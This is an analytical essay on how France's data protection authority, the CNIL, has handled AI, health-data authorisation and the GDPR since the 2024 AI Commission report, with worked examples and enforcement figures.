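# The CNIL and support for innovation after France's 2024 AI Commission report

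## The CNIL and its work on AI before March 2024

The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) is France's independent data protection authority. It supervises how companies and public bodies use personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Most AI systems learn from large collections of data, much of it personal, so the CNIL has a say in how French developers, hospitals and ministries build them. In March 2024, a government commission on AI led by the economist Philippe Aghion and the business executive Anne Bouverot (the AI Commission) asked for faster data protection procedures and for innovation to be added to the CNIL's legal mandate. The CNIL's guidance and French law have since changed. The AI Commission's influence on these changes depends on what the CNIL was already doing and which of its procedures it had the power to change itself.

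### The authority and its powers

Parliament created the CNIL with the Data Protection Act of 6 January 1978. It was France's first independent administrative authority (Massot, 2016, *Le contrôle de l’administration par une autorité administrative indépendante*). Its original task was to monitor the state's use of computers, and it gained control over private companies only gradually.

A college of 18 members makes the CNIL's collective decisions. The CNIL's *Status & Composition* (2025) lists six members of the highest courts, four parliamentarians, two members of the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (an advisory assembly) and the president of the commission on access to administrative documents. The other five are "qualified persons". The government picks three of them, and the presidents of the two houses of parliament pick one each. The President of the Republic names the CNIL's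 president, a post that Marie-Laure Denis, a member of the Council of State, took up in February 2019. Only the five qualified seats leave much room for people with a background in computing or business. In *Audition de Mme Marie-Laure Denis en vue de sa nomination*, Denis (2024) told deputies that those five members should bring technical skills and represent both citizens and the organisations that use data, particularly private companies.

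The CNIL advises, authorises and punishes, with very different legal force in each role. Its advice on draft laws and decrees is not binding. The government must ask for its opinion on certain texts, but the CNIL (2023) stresses in its brochure *La CNIL en bref* that an opinion is neither an authorisation nor a refusal. It issued 102 opinions in 2023. It also writes guidelines and recommendations for organisations on how to comply, and offers some of them individual help.

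Authorisation is a stronger power but covers a much narrower area, mostly health. The CNIL dealt with 453 health authorisation files in 2022. For 2023, Vallet's *Intelligence artificielle et protection des données* gives 520 files in health and research, which seems to be a slightly wider count.

The CNIL then inspects organisations and punishes breaches. Vallet, who works in its AI department, counts 340 inspections, 168 formal notices to comply and 42 sanctions in 2023. After an inspection, the president decides whether to close the case, issue a notice or refer it to the restricted committee, a group of college members with its own chair. Only this committee can impose fines, of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover. By Denis's figures, ten sanctions against large technology companies made up €510 million of the €594 million in fines since 2019, leaving about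 €84 million for the other 93.

### From approval in advance to later checks

The maximum fine was €150,000 until shortly before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. The increase was part of a wider shift from prior formalities to later checks. Under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, an organisation had to declare its files to the authority or ask for permission before it began. In *Avis présenté au nom de la commission des affaires sociales*, a National Assembly committee's opinion on the bill that adapted French law to the GDPR, Gaillot (2018) compares that system to administrative policing. The GDPR dropped most of those formalities. An organisation now keeps a register of what it does with data, assesses the impact of risky projects and in many cases appoints a data protection officer. It must be able to show that it complies if the authority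 checks.

Under the reform, companies no longer needed permission, but they also no longer received an official answer and bore the risk of having misread the law. Gaillot found that public and private organisations described the new framework as a source of real anxiety. Their later demand for legal certainty, meaning the ability to know in advance whether a planned use of data is lawful, arose partly from this reform.

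The new approach applied only partly to health research. The GDPR treats health data as sensitive and forbids its use, with exceptions, and it lets member states add conditions. The French government made full use of this freedom. According to Gaillot, it wanted to keep the existing balance between research and patient protection, with a simpler declaration as the usual procedure and prior authorisation as the exception. There is a reasonable case for this, since medical records can expose a person to discrimination, researchers can sometimes re-identify patients in files without names, and a fine after a leak does not restore anyone's privacy.

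The objections are just as old. The government's impact study for the bill called authorisation times incompatible with the demands of the modern economy. Inserm, the national medical research institute, warned Gaillot that researchers would now have to both complete formalities and document their compliance, and that France might lose ground to countries with simpler rules. The bill offered one remedy, which was to treat the CNIL's silence as acceptance. So the complaint about slow health procedures was at least six years old when the AI Commission took it up, and the requirement behind it came from parliament.

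### One hospital study, two routes

Suppose that in early 2024 a public hospital wants to train a model to predict heart failure from ten years of patient records, and needs data engineers from outside the care team. Because the engineers would have access to the records, the study would not count as internal research, which the doctors who treated the patients carry out themselves, on data from that care and for their own use only. The CNIL's *Recherches en santé réalisées en France* (2024) requires no formality for internal research, only a file documenting compliance.

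The easier of the two remaining routes is a declaration. The CNIL publishes reference methodologies, which are standard sets of conditions for common types of research, and a hospital that declares it meets them all can start without individual approval. For a study that reuses existing records the relevant one is MR-004, in force since 2018. The Health Data Hub's *Mode d’emploi de la MR-004* (2020) presents it as a bargain in which the researcher skips the authorisation request and takes on a list of commitments. (The Health Data Hub is the public body that runs the national health data platform.)

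Under the commitments the CNIL (2024) set out in January 2024, the study must serve the public interest, and its protocol must justify scientifically each kind of data it uses. The methodology permits only listed kinds of data, which exclude social security numbers, precise geographical coordinates and religious opinions. The hospital must carry out an impact assessment, enter the study in a public directory and keep patient data for no more than two years after the last publication. It must also inform each patient about each project, unless the patient already has the information or an earlier notice mentioned possible reuse and pointed to a source such as a website listing new studies.

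A study of this kind is most likely to fail on that duty to inform. Some of the patients from ten years ago have moved or died, and the notices they received may not have mentioned reuse. The GDPR exempts a researcher from contacting people where this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but a hospital that relies on the exemption can no longer use MR-004 and must ask for authorisation. Free-text notes could also cause problems, since a doctor may have written down a patient's religion. Two years may be too short for a team that wants to keep its training data to audit or retrain the model. Under the decision tree of the CNIL (2024), a project must match the methodology in every respect.

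The hospital then prepares a full application and sends it to the Health Data Hub, which acts as the single secretariat. The Hub passes the file to CESREES, a committee that gives an opinion on the science and ethics of health studies. The file then goes to the CNIL, and the engineers may not access the data until the CNIL has agreed. The time limits go back to the health reform of 2015, when Geoffroy's *Sous-amendement n° AS1779* gave the expert committee of the day one month. The CNIL already had two months, renewable once. Under those limits, the reviews could take five months, not counting the hospital's time on the file.

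In *Délibération 2023-146 du 21 décembre 2023* (2024), the CNIL's college authorised the Health Data Hub to build a data warehouse called EMC2, but each later study using its data still needed its own formalities.

The CNIL could not abolish prior authorisation, which is required by statute, but it could influence how many projects needed it. Each condition it loosens in a reference methodology allows some studies to avoid authorisation and take a quicker route. The wording of MR-004, one of these methodologies, dated from 2018, before hospitals were training models on any significant scale.

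### Why AI training fits the GDPR badly

Outside health, AI developers usually need no permission, but they have difficulty complying with the GDPR's general rules. The GDPR requires a specific purpose, fixed before anyone collects the data. A hospital that wants to predict heart failure can easily state its purpose, but the developer of a large language model cannot, because customers will later use the model to write code, summarise contracts and do many other things nobody has listed. The GDPR also limits data to what the purpose requires, a principle known as minimisation. But developers have generally found that models improve with more data, and they often cannot tell beforehand which documents will matter.

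Every use of personal data must also have one of six legal bases. Consent is the best known, but a developer who gathers text from millions of web pages has no practical way to ask for it. Private companies usually rely instead on legitimate interest, which allows them to use data without consent if the interest is lawful, the use is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh the interest.

Suppose a company trains a model on public forum posts. Building a product to sell is a lawful interest. It is less clear that using the posts is necessary, because the company might get the same result with fewer posts or with the names removed. The weighing of rights depends on what the posts reveal, whether the people who wrote them could have expected this use, and whether they have a workable way to object. The company makes this judgement itself before it starts, and the CNIL may disagree years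 later.

Some rights are hard to honour once a model has been trained. Denis (2023), in *Audition devant la Commission des lois de l’Assemblée nationale*, told deputies that nobody could correct a person's data inside a trained model without retraining the entire model, and that developers would have to use add-on modules to correct its errors.

### What the CNIL had done by January 2024

The CNIL had worked on AI since 2017, when it held a public debate on algorithms and published a report on their ethics. On 5 April 2022 it published web pages on AI and the GDPR, with a self-assessment guide for professionals. It expanded this work in 2023. In January the CNIL (2023) announced an AI department of five staff, including lawyers and engineers, and promised recommendations on training datasets. One reason it gave was that many organisations had asked whether certain uses of data were legal.

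The CNIL published *Artificial intelligence: the action plan of the CNIL* (2023) on 16 May 2023. The plan had four strands: understanding AI systems, guiding their development, supporting innovative companies, and auditing. In it, the CNIL acknowledged that developers were unsure how the GDPR applied to them, above all in training generative models. It listed the questions it meant to answer, including purpose, the selection of data, and the division of responsibility between those who build datasets and those who build models. It also disclosed that it had received several complaints against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and had opened an investigation. On 27 July, in *Travaux sur la constitution de bases de données pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2023), the CNIL asked developers for concrete examples of how they assembled their data.

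Denis spoke on 11 September 2023 at a hearing of the National Assembly's inquiry into generative AI and personal data. Her speech was organised around understanding, supporting and checking. She said the EU's AI Act would not apply until 2025 at the earliest and companies needed concrete answers in the meantime. She promised a doctrine on generative AI and the GDPR by the end of the year. As evidence of the CNIL's support, she cited a call for projects on AI in public services and closer help for three technology companies, including Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. She claimed that few independent authorities had done as much for innovators, and said the CNIL would need more staff to expand this work.

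The first guidance sheets for developers appeared on 11 October 2023, as drafts for public consultation; the CNIL's English notice of the consultation followed on 16 October. Some in the industry had argued that the GDPR's principles would hinder AI research or even prevent it. In the CNIL's *Artificial intelligence: CNIL unveils its first answers*, the authority rejected that view and gave fairly accommodating readings of the rules:

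- A developer need not foresee every application at the training stage, provided it has defined the type of system and its main possible functions.
- Very large datasets are acceptable if the developer has selected the data and left out personal data it does not need.
- Developers may keep training data for a long time if they can justify it.
- They may reuse data from the public internet, unless someone collected it in a manifestly unlawful way, and provided the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

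These answers removed the fear that the GDPR ruled out large-scale training as such, but developers still had to judge a good deal for themselves. A start-up and its lawyers can disagree, for instance, about whether a new purpose is "compatible". The sheet on legitimate interest, which mattered most to many private developers, was still to come. DAC Beachcroft's *French data protection agency CNIL issues first AI guidance*, a law firm's note on the first sheets, listed it among those due before the end of the year. The CNIL published the final versions of the first sheets only in 2024, after the AI Commission had reported.

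Denis set out her plans for a second term in written answers to the National Assembly's law committee on 15 January 2024, two months before that report. She acknowledged the limits of the CNIL's "sandbox", in which its experts advise a few selected projects for six months. Despite the name, the CNIL could not temporarily exempt these projects from the rules, because the Data Protection Act did not allow it. Since 2021 the programme had supported 12 organisations in depth and 17 more lightly, with between 25 and 60 applicants for each call. Participants said it was useful, but it was far too small to settle legal questions for a whole industry.

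She wanted more sanctions as well as more support. The CNIL had issued 24 sanctions in 2023 under a simplified procedure for lesser cases, and she aimed for about a hundred a year. She also wanted to increase ordinary sanctions from around twenty a year to thirty. She proposed that the college issue fewer opinions on minor government decrees and more guidelines and recommendations that would give organisations using data some legal certainty.

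## The AI Commission's case for reform

Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, set up the French Artificial Intelligence Commission in September 2023 and asked it for realistic proposals to put France at the forefront of AI. Besides its two chairs, the commission had thirteen members, including Arthur Mensch, who runs the model developer Mistral AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, the former digital minister Cédric O and the trade unionist Franca Salis-Madinier. All sat in a personal capacity. The commission held some 600 hearings, including one with the CNIL, and delivered its report, *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024), to the President of the Republic on 13 March 2024. The report's 25 recommendations were priced at €27 billion over five years. They represent a majority consensus, so some members may not have agreed with every recommendation. The section on personal data takes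 up about three pages.

### From the need for data to the rules on health research

The AI Commission argued that developers need large amounts of reliable data, and that much of the useful data in health and education is personal. A tutoring model, for example, would probably have to learn from conversations between pupils and teachers. The Commission's main example of what good data can do was the discovery of a new antibiotic against *Staphylococcus aureus*, for which researchers trained a system on almost 40,000 results about the structure of existing antibiotics. This is a small dataset by AI standards, so the example supports the point about quality. But the data was about molecules and included nothing personal, so the discovery is not evidence of what easier access to patient records would bring. The Commission also conceded that generative AI needs cultural data more than personal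 data.

On this account, speed matters because of competition. If French researchers get their data late or under heavy constraints, the companies already in the lead pull further ahead, and foreign rivals may turn French research into products first. The AI Commission pointed out that only the digital giants have hundreds of millions of users whose activity supplies new data every day. Lacking such data is a handicap for a start-up building a consumer service. It is less obviously a handicap in health, where large companies do not own the hospital records they want and have to follow the same procedures as small ones. Delay in health helps large companies mainly because they have the resources to wait.

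The AI Commission then traced part of the delay to French rules that the EU does not require. It argued that France had not completed the GDPR's move from prior approval to later checks. In health research, the slightest deviation from a reference methodology triggered prior authorisation, with up to three levels of approval, so the simplified route remained the exception in practice. Gaillot recorded in 2018 that the government intended the simplified route to be the norm.

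The AI Commission did not list the three levels. Two are CESREES and the CNIL, and the third may be the hospitals' own scientific and ethics committees, which the report criticises elsewhere as too small to handle every request for data. Outside health, the Commission objected to the rule that the state needs a decree that has gone through the Council of State to use personal data for public order, security or justice. It said this makes even a minor change laborious, but made no specific proposal.

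The rest of the argument concerns the GDPR itself, which protects people as individuals, while AI systems learn from data in bulk. The AI Commission found several of the regulation's concepts awkward to apply:

- The "data controller" is whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and carries most of the legal responsibility. When one company trains a model and another puts it to use, it is not clear how they should divide that responsibility.
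- The purpose of a generative model is hard to fix in advance, a problem the CNIL had already begun to address in its first guidance sheets.
- Data falls outside the GDPR only once someone has anonymised it, yet new techniques are making it easier to identify people in anonymised files.

The point about anonymised files is hard to reconcile with the rest of the case for reform. If records without names are less safe than they look, that is a reason to take more care before a hospital releases them, and prior authorisation is one way to do so. The AI Commission instead concluded that people should be able to manage data collectively. Associations, trade unions or other groups could negotiate over its use, which might protect their members against global companies better than individual rights do. For example, a patients' association might agree terms with a developer on behalf of everyone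 with a particular disease.

### What Recommendation 15 asked for

Recommendation 15 is one vague sentence about transforming "our approach to personal data to protect while facilitating innovation". The explanation that follows contains the specific demands, most of which were for bodies other than the CNIL to carry out.

| Demand | Who could act on it |
|---|---|
| End prior authorisation for access to health data | Parliament, because statute requires it |
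| Shorten the CNIL's response times | The CNIL in part, within its staffing and the legal procedure |
| Add innovation to the CNIL's mandate | Parliament, by amending the Data Protection Act |
| Broaden the skills in the college (innovation, research and so on) | Parliament for the make-up of the seats; those who appoint the qualified members for the people in them |
| Increase the CNIL's resources | Government and parliament, through the budget |
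| Coordinate the regulators of data and digital technology | Government and the regulators together |
| Develop collective governance of data | Organisations and public bodies within the GDPR; the EU for any change to it |

The AI Commission named the Prime Minister's Office and the Ministry of Justice to lead this recommendation. It costed the recommendation at €16 million over five years, compared with €3 billion for Recommendation 10, on the circulation of data and the use of AI in health care. In its summary, the Commission called for abolishing "certain" prior authorisation procedures for health data, but in its explanation of Recommendation 15 it proposed eliminating them without that limit. Lawmakers could have read this as a call either to exempt low-risk studies or to scrap the whole system.

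The AI Commission demanded that innovation be added to the CNIL's mandate, but again did not explain what the CNIL should do differently when innovation and data protection conflict. French law cannot instruct the CNIL to apply the GDPR less strictly. A new mission could therefore affect how the CNIL spends its staff's time, whom it consults and how early it gives answers, but it could hardly make an unlawful use of data lawful.

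Removing the authorisation requirement would also trade legal certainty for speed. Hospitals would start sooner but, like other organisations since 2018, would have no official answer on whether they were complying with the law. They would need clearer guidance, and the CNIL would need staff to provide it, so the request for more resources is essential to the package.

### Who the criticism was aimed at

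The GDPR allows member states to add conditions for health data. In a footnote, the AI Commission attributed the surviving health procedures to "the national legislator", which had used this freedom to maintain or even strengthen them. The main text described them more loosely as procedures "not provided for under European law", which could be misread to mean that France was breaking EU rules.

The AI Commission also praised the CNIL's recent work. It cited the AI department created in 2023 and the guidance sheets for developers as signs that the authority was consolidating its support for innovators, and presented its own proposals as a way "to go further". It also saw obstacles besides the CNIL to the use of health data. It noted that hospitals each try to earn money from their records, partly to pay for their computer systems. It described the obstacles to opening up public data as practical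 rather than legal, in a passage that gives health data for research as one example.

The report's summary is harsher on the CNIL than the full text. It calls for a new mandate, a different board and faster replies, but leaves out parliament's responsibility and the work done in 2023.

The chairs were conciliatory when they appeared on 26 March 2024 before OPECST, parliament's office for assessing science and technology, and a Senate delegation on long-term policy. According to the minutes, OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), Bouverot spoke of strengthening the role of both the CNIL and the GDPR. Senator Sonia de La Provôté said their report seemed to treat protection in health care as an obstacle. She argued that it would be less of one if France dealt early with patient protection, doctors' liability and training. Bouverot replied that the CNIL should keep its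 protective role and receive extra resources for a role in innovation, so that companies could foresee difficulties before launching a service. Prior authorisation could give way to accountability and checks after the fact.

Both chairs simplified the law in their remarks. Bouverot told OPECST that using health data in research required prior authorisation, omitting the declaration route and internal research. Aghion contrasted the GDPR, under which control comes largely after the fact, with the CNIL, where it still came beforehand. He also wanted to strengthen the CNIL, but his wording made it sound as if the authority had created a rule that, according to his own report, parliament had chosen to keep.

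Coverage of the report varied with the audience. Brussels Signal's *French AI push ‘will cost €5 billion a year,’ report finds* (2024) led with the cost and competition with the United States and China. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, highlighted the reform of the CNIL's mandate and board, the end of certain authorisations and shorter response times. Its three-sentence summary left out the extra resources and the credit given to the CNIL, so it read more like a list of complaints.

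### What the AI Commission could prove

The commission's legal argument is sound. France kept authorisation requirements that EU law does not impose, and small deviations from a reference methodology trigger them.

The AI Commission gave much less evidence for its claims about harm. It wrote that companies, researchers, public institutions and associations widely agreed that access to data was too difficult. After 600 hearings, it was well placed to know that the complaint was common. But its section on personal data gives no average waiting time, no number of studies delayed or abandoned, and no example of a French health project that lost out to a foreign rival while it waited. The Commission cited a December 2023 report on health data, by a mission under Jérôme Marchand-Arvier, to support its claim that the simplified route was the exception, but it did not give the share of projects that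 took each route.

The available CNIL figures do not settle the matter either. Vallet's count of health and research files shows how much work passed through the authority, but not how long each file took. Establishing whether authorisation was really the usual route would also require the number of studies that went ahead on a declaration. The legal time limits for the two reviews do not show how long researchers waited. The wait may have been shorter than the limits, or longer if a file was returned as incomplete.

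The AI Commission gave many figures on Europe's general lag. For example, investors funded 2.5 times as many AI companies in the United States as in Europe between 2013 and 2022. Such figures compare continents, so they cannot show the effect of rules that only France has. A better test would compare French health researchers with those in an EU country that does not require prior authorisation. The report's closest comparison is its remark that French companies had taken up AI more slowly than those in Scandinavia, where the GDPR also applies, but this concerns business in general. The AI Commission attributed France's weakness in innovation to bureaucracy, aversion to risk and a lack of public engagement with technology, and the first remedy it proposed was more investment. Denis later made a similar point when he replied that regulation did not cause Europe's lag.

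Authorisation may still have done damage. Several months is a long time for a small team with a fixed grant, and some researchers may never have applied. But the AI Commission did not measure that damage or estimate how many leaks or misuses of patient data the checks had prevented. Its evidence provided good grounds for widening the declaration route but weaker grounds for abolishing authorisation.

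### The deputies who wanted a larger CNIL

A month earlier, two members of the National Assembly's law committee had proposed a different reform. In *Les défis de l’intelligence artificielle générative*, Pradal and Rambaud (2024) recommended turning the CNIL into a High Authority responsible for both data protection and the control of generative AI, with many more experts able to inspect complex algorithms. They reasoned that personal data matters at every stage of a generative model, from training to output, and that only the CNIL had the expertise to judge such models against the GDPR. They found little enthusiasm or initiative in most of the administrations they consulted, and named the CNIL as the exception.

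The deputies Pradal and Rambaud largely agreed with the AI Commission on support for companies. Businesses had told them that they feared making legal mistakes that could later doom their products. The deputies welcomed the CNIL's efforts to advise companies but thought it lacked sufficient resources, and they wanted advisers who understood the digital sector and its finances as well as the law. They also worried that rigid legislation would favour companies that could afford lawyers. They preferred non-binding guidance, coordinated among European authorities, for AI systems not yet on the market. This guidance might include a more flexible reading of the GDPR so that developers could train models in Europe. They did not want to exempt anyone from the GDPR, and recommended imposing it on every generative AI service offered in the EU.

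The two reports differed on how much power the CNIL should have over AI. The AI Commission opposed making a single authority enforce the EU's AI Act in France, because sector regulators would then have less reason to develop their own skills. It wanted supervisors close to each market, with shared technical resources. Pradal and Rambaud wanted one authority to lead, in coordination with Arcom, the regulator of broadcasting and online platforms. Their recommendations on the CNIL did not propose changing prior authorisation for health data.

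## The CNIL's answer in words and in practice

No direct reply to the AI Commission from Denis or the CNIL in spring 2024 has come to light. Denis did not mention the Commission in her foreword to the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2023* (2024), published in April, though she may have written it too early to do so. In her 10 June speech, *Colloque Privacy Symposium 2024, Venise, Italie* (Denis, 2024), she discussed elections, street cameras and anonymity online, but again did not mention the Commission.

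The CNIL's college adopted its first recommendation on AI on 18 January 2024, eight weeks before the AI Commission reported, so it was not a reply to the Commission. The CNIL (2024) published the recommendation in April. In July it presented a second set of drafts as showing how the GDPR enables innovative AI.

At the time, Denis thought the CNIL should put support before sanctions. She wrote in the foreword that support prepares for the future, while sanctions punish past conduct. She added that support works partly because companies fear sanctions.

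### Why the CNIL thinks rules help innovators

According to the minutes, Ville de Paris' *5 ans après le rapport de 2018, quelles évolutions pour l’IA ?* (2025), the CNIL's secretary general, Louis Dutheillet de Lamothe, told Paris city councillors in September 2024 that the CNIL kept hearing from companies that did not know whether their projects were legal. They feared that someone would later declare a project illegal and that their bank would then cut off its funding. If the regulator sets out its conditions in writing, a developer can show them to the bank.

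He described the guidance as a bargain in which the CNIL would treat a company as compliant if it respected the safeguards. The CNIL was publishing before the European authorities had agreed a position, and he accepted that a court might contradict part of the guidance. In that case, the CNIL would tell companies and give them time to adapt.

The CNIL's advice gives companies less than full legal certainty. The French tax authority can issue a *rescrit*, a ruling that protects the taxpayer even if it turns out to be wrong. Dutheillet de Lamothe said the CNIL could not do the same without a new law. He ruled out fining companies for following its advice, but a court can still overturn the CNIL's position. A start-up that followed the guidance might then have to change its product, though it would probably escape a fine.

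Denis defended regulation more broadly before the National Assembly's law committee on 17 December 2025, without mentioning the AI Commission. She rejected the idea that regulation had caused Europe's lag in AI, arguing that most of the EU's AI rules did not yet apply and that Europe had only 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 50% for the United States and 40% for China (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 24*, 2025).

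The first reason is a good answer to critics of the AI Act, since rules that are not yet in force can do harm only by worrying companies and investors. But the AI Commission had complained about the GDPR, which had applied since 2018, and about prior authorisation in French health research, which is older still.

The venture capital figure is harder to interpret. It shows that European companies are short of money, but investors may be staying away partly because of the rules. Europe's share before and after 2018 would be more informative, as would a comparison with a country that has similar rules and more capital. Denis drew the fairly modest conclusion that regulation was probably not the only factor to examine. The figure supports that conclusion but does not show that regulation played no part.

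She also argued that people who worry about their jobs and privacy will accept AI more readily if it is properly regulated. She gave no evidence that adoption is faster where regulators are stricter. She told the same hearing that 80% of pupils already use AI, so most pupils evidently started using it without that reassurance. Trust may matter more when a hospital asks patients to let it reuse their records, because patients who distrust the project can object.

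### Training a chatbot on scraped web pages

In 2025, the CNIL issued two sets of guidance that matter for most private developers. The February set, summarised in the CNIL's *AI and GDPR* (2025), covers informing people and handling their rights. The guidance on legitimate interest followed in June, about eighteen months after developers had been led to expect it.

Suppose a start-up wants to train a chatbot on pages scraped from newspapers, personal blogs, a gardening forum and a support forum for people with bipolar disorder. The pages contain names and life stories, so the GDPR applies to the collection. It may also apply to the finished model, because a large language model can memorise and repeat passages from its training data. The CNIL accepts, however, that some models are anonymous and fall outside the GDPR.

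The start-up could probably state its purpose as "a general-purpose chatbot that answers questions and drafts text", since the CNIL kept the flexible approach of its 2023 drafts. The start-up's legal basis will be legitimate interest.

Selling a chatbot is a lawful interest, so the difficulty lies in the other two conditions:

- **Necessity.** The start-up needs a great deal of ordinary French, but it does not obviously need email addresses, phone numbers or the bipolar forum. It should filter out the contact details and ask whether it could get the same result without the forum.
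- **A balance with people's rights.** The author of a newspaper column expects strangers to read it. Someone describing a manic episode to fellow patients expects something quite different, even if the page is technically public. A site that tells automated collectors to stay out, for instance in its robots.txt file, also gives its users reason to think that nobody will harvest their posts.

On this reasoning, the start-up should drop the support forum, which also contains health data and so falls under the GDPR's stricter rules on sensitive information. It can make a better case for using the other sources if it excludes sites that refuse scraping and gives people an easy way to object before training begins. The CNIL's 2023 conditions for reusing online data still apply.

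The start-up must also tell people what it is doing with their data. It has no address for most of the bloggers and gardeners, and tracing them would mean collecting more personal data. The CNIL therefore accepts a general notice on the developer's website when the developer cannot contact people directly. For a model trained on many sources, the developer usually need only name the categories of source or list a few important ones.

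Suppose a blogger finds that the chatbot gives out her old home address and asks the start-up to delete it. The start-up can easily remove her page from the stored training data, but removing the address from the model may require retraining, and the start-up may be unable to tell where in the model the information lies. The CNIL says cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulty can justify refusing a request in some cases. Where the developer must guarantee the right, the CNIL will consider what solutions are reasonable for it and may allow extra time. One such solution might be a filter that stops the chatbot from giving out the address, though the address could still be in the model.

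This approach is generous to developers, but it gives those who build a model that is hard to correct a reason for not correcting it. To guard against this, the CNIL asks developers to take precautions earlier, by making models anonymous where this does not defeat their purpose and finding ways to stop them from disclosing confidential data. If the CNIL does not hold developers to those precautions, the right to deletion will have little effect once training is over.

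### Where the CNIL gave way

The consultations changed the guidance in at least one respect that matters to developers. Contributors disagreed about how precisely developers should identify their sources, especially whether to list web addresses and domain names. In its summary of the replies, the CNIL (2025) reports that some wanted the level of detail to depend on the risk to people, and said that long lists would be difficult to produce and might help attackers extract data from the model. Others said that people usually do not know that developers are using their data, and that addresses and domain names would help them find out.

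The CNIL partly changed its approach. The final guidance, with its categories and handful of key sources, is closer to what the first group wanted. But the CNIL kept both the duty to inform people whose data a model may have memorised and their rights over models that contain personal data.

The people who asked for more detail had a strong argument. A blogger who reads that a chatbot was trained on "publicly accessible blogs and forums" cannot tell whether hers was among them, or whether she has anything to object to. The security argument is a reason not to publish the exact address of every page, but a less convincing reason to withhold domain names, at least for large sites.

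The difficulty in the consultation on legitimate interest, which opened in June 2024, was that a chatbot trained in France will probably have users in Germany and Italy, whose authorities may read the GDPR differently. The CNIL (2025) answered by pointing to joint work in the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities sit together. The board had already adopted an opinion on AI models and was preparing guidelines on scraping and on how the GDPR fits with the AI Act. Developers who had waited for the CNIL's answer therefore still had to watch for the board's guidelines.

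The overlap between the GDPR and the AI Act was still a concern a year later. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR-AI Act interplay is key priority for French digital regulator*, reports that Nacera Bekhat, the CNIL's head of economic affairs, promised to prioritize guidance on complying with both. Bekhat warned that companies would face a needless burden if they treated the two as separate exercises.

### Help for individual projects

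General guidance cannot settle every case, so the CNIL also advises some projects directly through two programmes. One is a sandbox with a theme each year. It covered health data in 2021, educational technology in 2022 and AI in public services in 2023, when the CNIL chose eight projects. The theme for 2024–2025 was services for an ageing population. The CNIL launched the other, enhanced support, in February 2023. It has no theme and is meant for companies that could become important in digital innovation.

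Under enhanced support, a company works with CNIL staff for six months. Dutheillet de Lamothe told the councillors that the two sides draw up a list of legal and technical problems, then meet every two weeks or every month to work through them one by one. He thought enhanced support suited projects with questions that only the regulator, and not their own lawyers, could answer. The CNIL publishes lessons from the sandbox so that other organisations can use them.

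Both programmes take a lot of staff time, and the few places do not always go to the organisations that most need help. In 2025, Denis gave the deputies the examples of Docaposte, the digital arm of the French postal group, and the lottery operator La Française des Jeux. Both companies can presumably afford lawyers. A five-person start-up is more likely to depend on the published guidance or a written answer.

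The CNIL has also had a team of three economists since 2023. They study how companies make money from personal data and measure the economic effects of the CNIL's decisions. For example, if the CNIL were choosing between two ways of informing people about scraping, the economists could estimate what each would cost a small developer. The team provides some of the expertise that the AI Commission wanted, but its economists are staff, whereas Recommendation 15 concerned the members of the college.

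### Advice and enforcement in numbers

Denis gave the deputies totals for 2024 and 2025, with two weeks of 2025 left. She counted 13 guides and recommendations and 2,679 answers to requests for advice, against 628 inspections, 148 sanctions and more than €535 million in fines. The totals cover two years, so the comparison with 2023 has to use annual averages.

| Activity | 2023 | 2024–2025, total | 2024–2025, average per year |
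|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 1,651 received | 2,679 answered | about 1,340 |
| Health files handled | 520, including research | 1,040 | 520 |
| Opinions on draft laws and decrees | 102 | 145 | about 73 |
| Inspections | 340 | 628 | 314 |
| Formal notices | 168 | 305 | about 153 |
| Sanctions | 42 | 148 | 74 |
| Fines | €89 million | over €535 million | over €267 million |

These figures do not show a move from enforcement to advice. The first row compares requests received with requests answered, so it cannot establish a fall, but it does not indicate a rise either. The 13 guides average between six and seven a year. In her foreword to the 2023 report, Denis put the number of recommendations and guides since 2019 at about fifty, or roughly ten a year, though she may have counted them differently. The CNIL handled health files at the same rate as before.

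The clearest change is that sanctions rose by about three quarters. In January 2024, before the AI Commission reported, Denis had announced that she wanted more of them. Many came from the simplified procedure for lesser cases, which had produced 119 sanctions since it came into use. The CNIL also gave fewer opinions on government texts, as Denis had wanted, but the political deadlock of 2024 may explain some of the drop. That September, Dutheillet de Lamothe was still waiting for the ministries to start working together again.

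The fines provide very little information about AI. A few large cases make up most of the total in any year. In 2023 the advertising company Criteo and Amazon's French logistics business accounted for €72 million of the €89 million in fines. In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google €325 million and the online retailer Shein €150 million in cases about cookies and advertising, and these two fines make up nearly nine tenths of the total for 2024 and 2025. Denis said that security failures featured in 15% of the CNIL's sanctions, but she did not say how many concerned AI.

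None of her examples of AI supervision ended in a fine. The CNIL carried out about ten inspections during the Paris Olympics, some of them on cameras whose software looks for unusual events in a crowd, and found no breaches. She also described a standoff with Meta over its use of people's data to train its AI, after which the company informed users and gave them a form to object. She said the threat of losing 450 million European consumers had helped. A developer could therefore reasonably worry about a long argument with the CNIL, but the €535 million is poor evidence that the developer would be heavily fined.

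### How far the CNIL would loosen the GDPR

So far the CNIL had been flexible in applying the existing rules. The European Commission's "digital omnibus", a proposal to simplify EU digital law, would change them. Denis told the deputies in December 2025 that the CNIL was not opposed in principle to adjusting the GDPR, especially as the EU had added so many other digital laws. The CNIL would say which changes it could not accept when the European Data Protection Board gave its opinion in early 2026.

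She had already said she did not want to narrow the definition of personal data or the right of access. Under the 2025 guidance, the start-up with the chatbot can inform people through a general notice and sometimes refuse a request, but it must be able to justify both. If a narrower definition meant its dataset no longer counted as personal, it would not need to justify anything, and the blogger would have no right to invoke. A weaker right of access would make it harder for the blogger to learn what the company held about her.

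Denis also gave an economic reason. She doubted that dismantling the rules would create European champions, and thought that weaker control over personal data would strengthen the largest technology companies. This is plausible for advertising cookies, since companies with huge audiences gain most from tracking them. It is less clear for AI training, where a small developer without a legal department might benefit more from simpler rules than Google. Pradal and Rambaud had raised the same worry.

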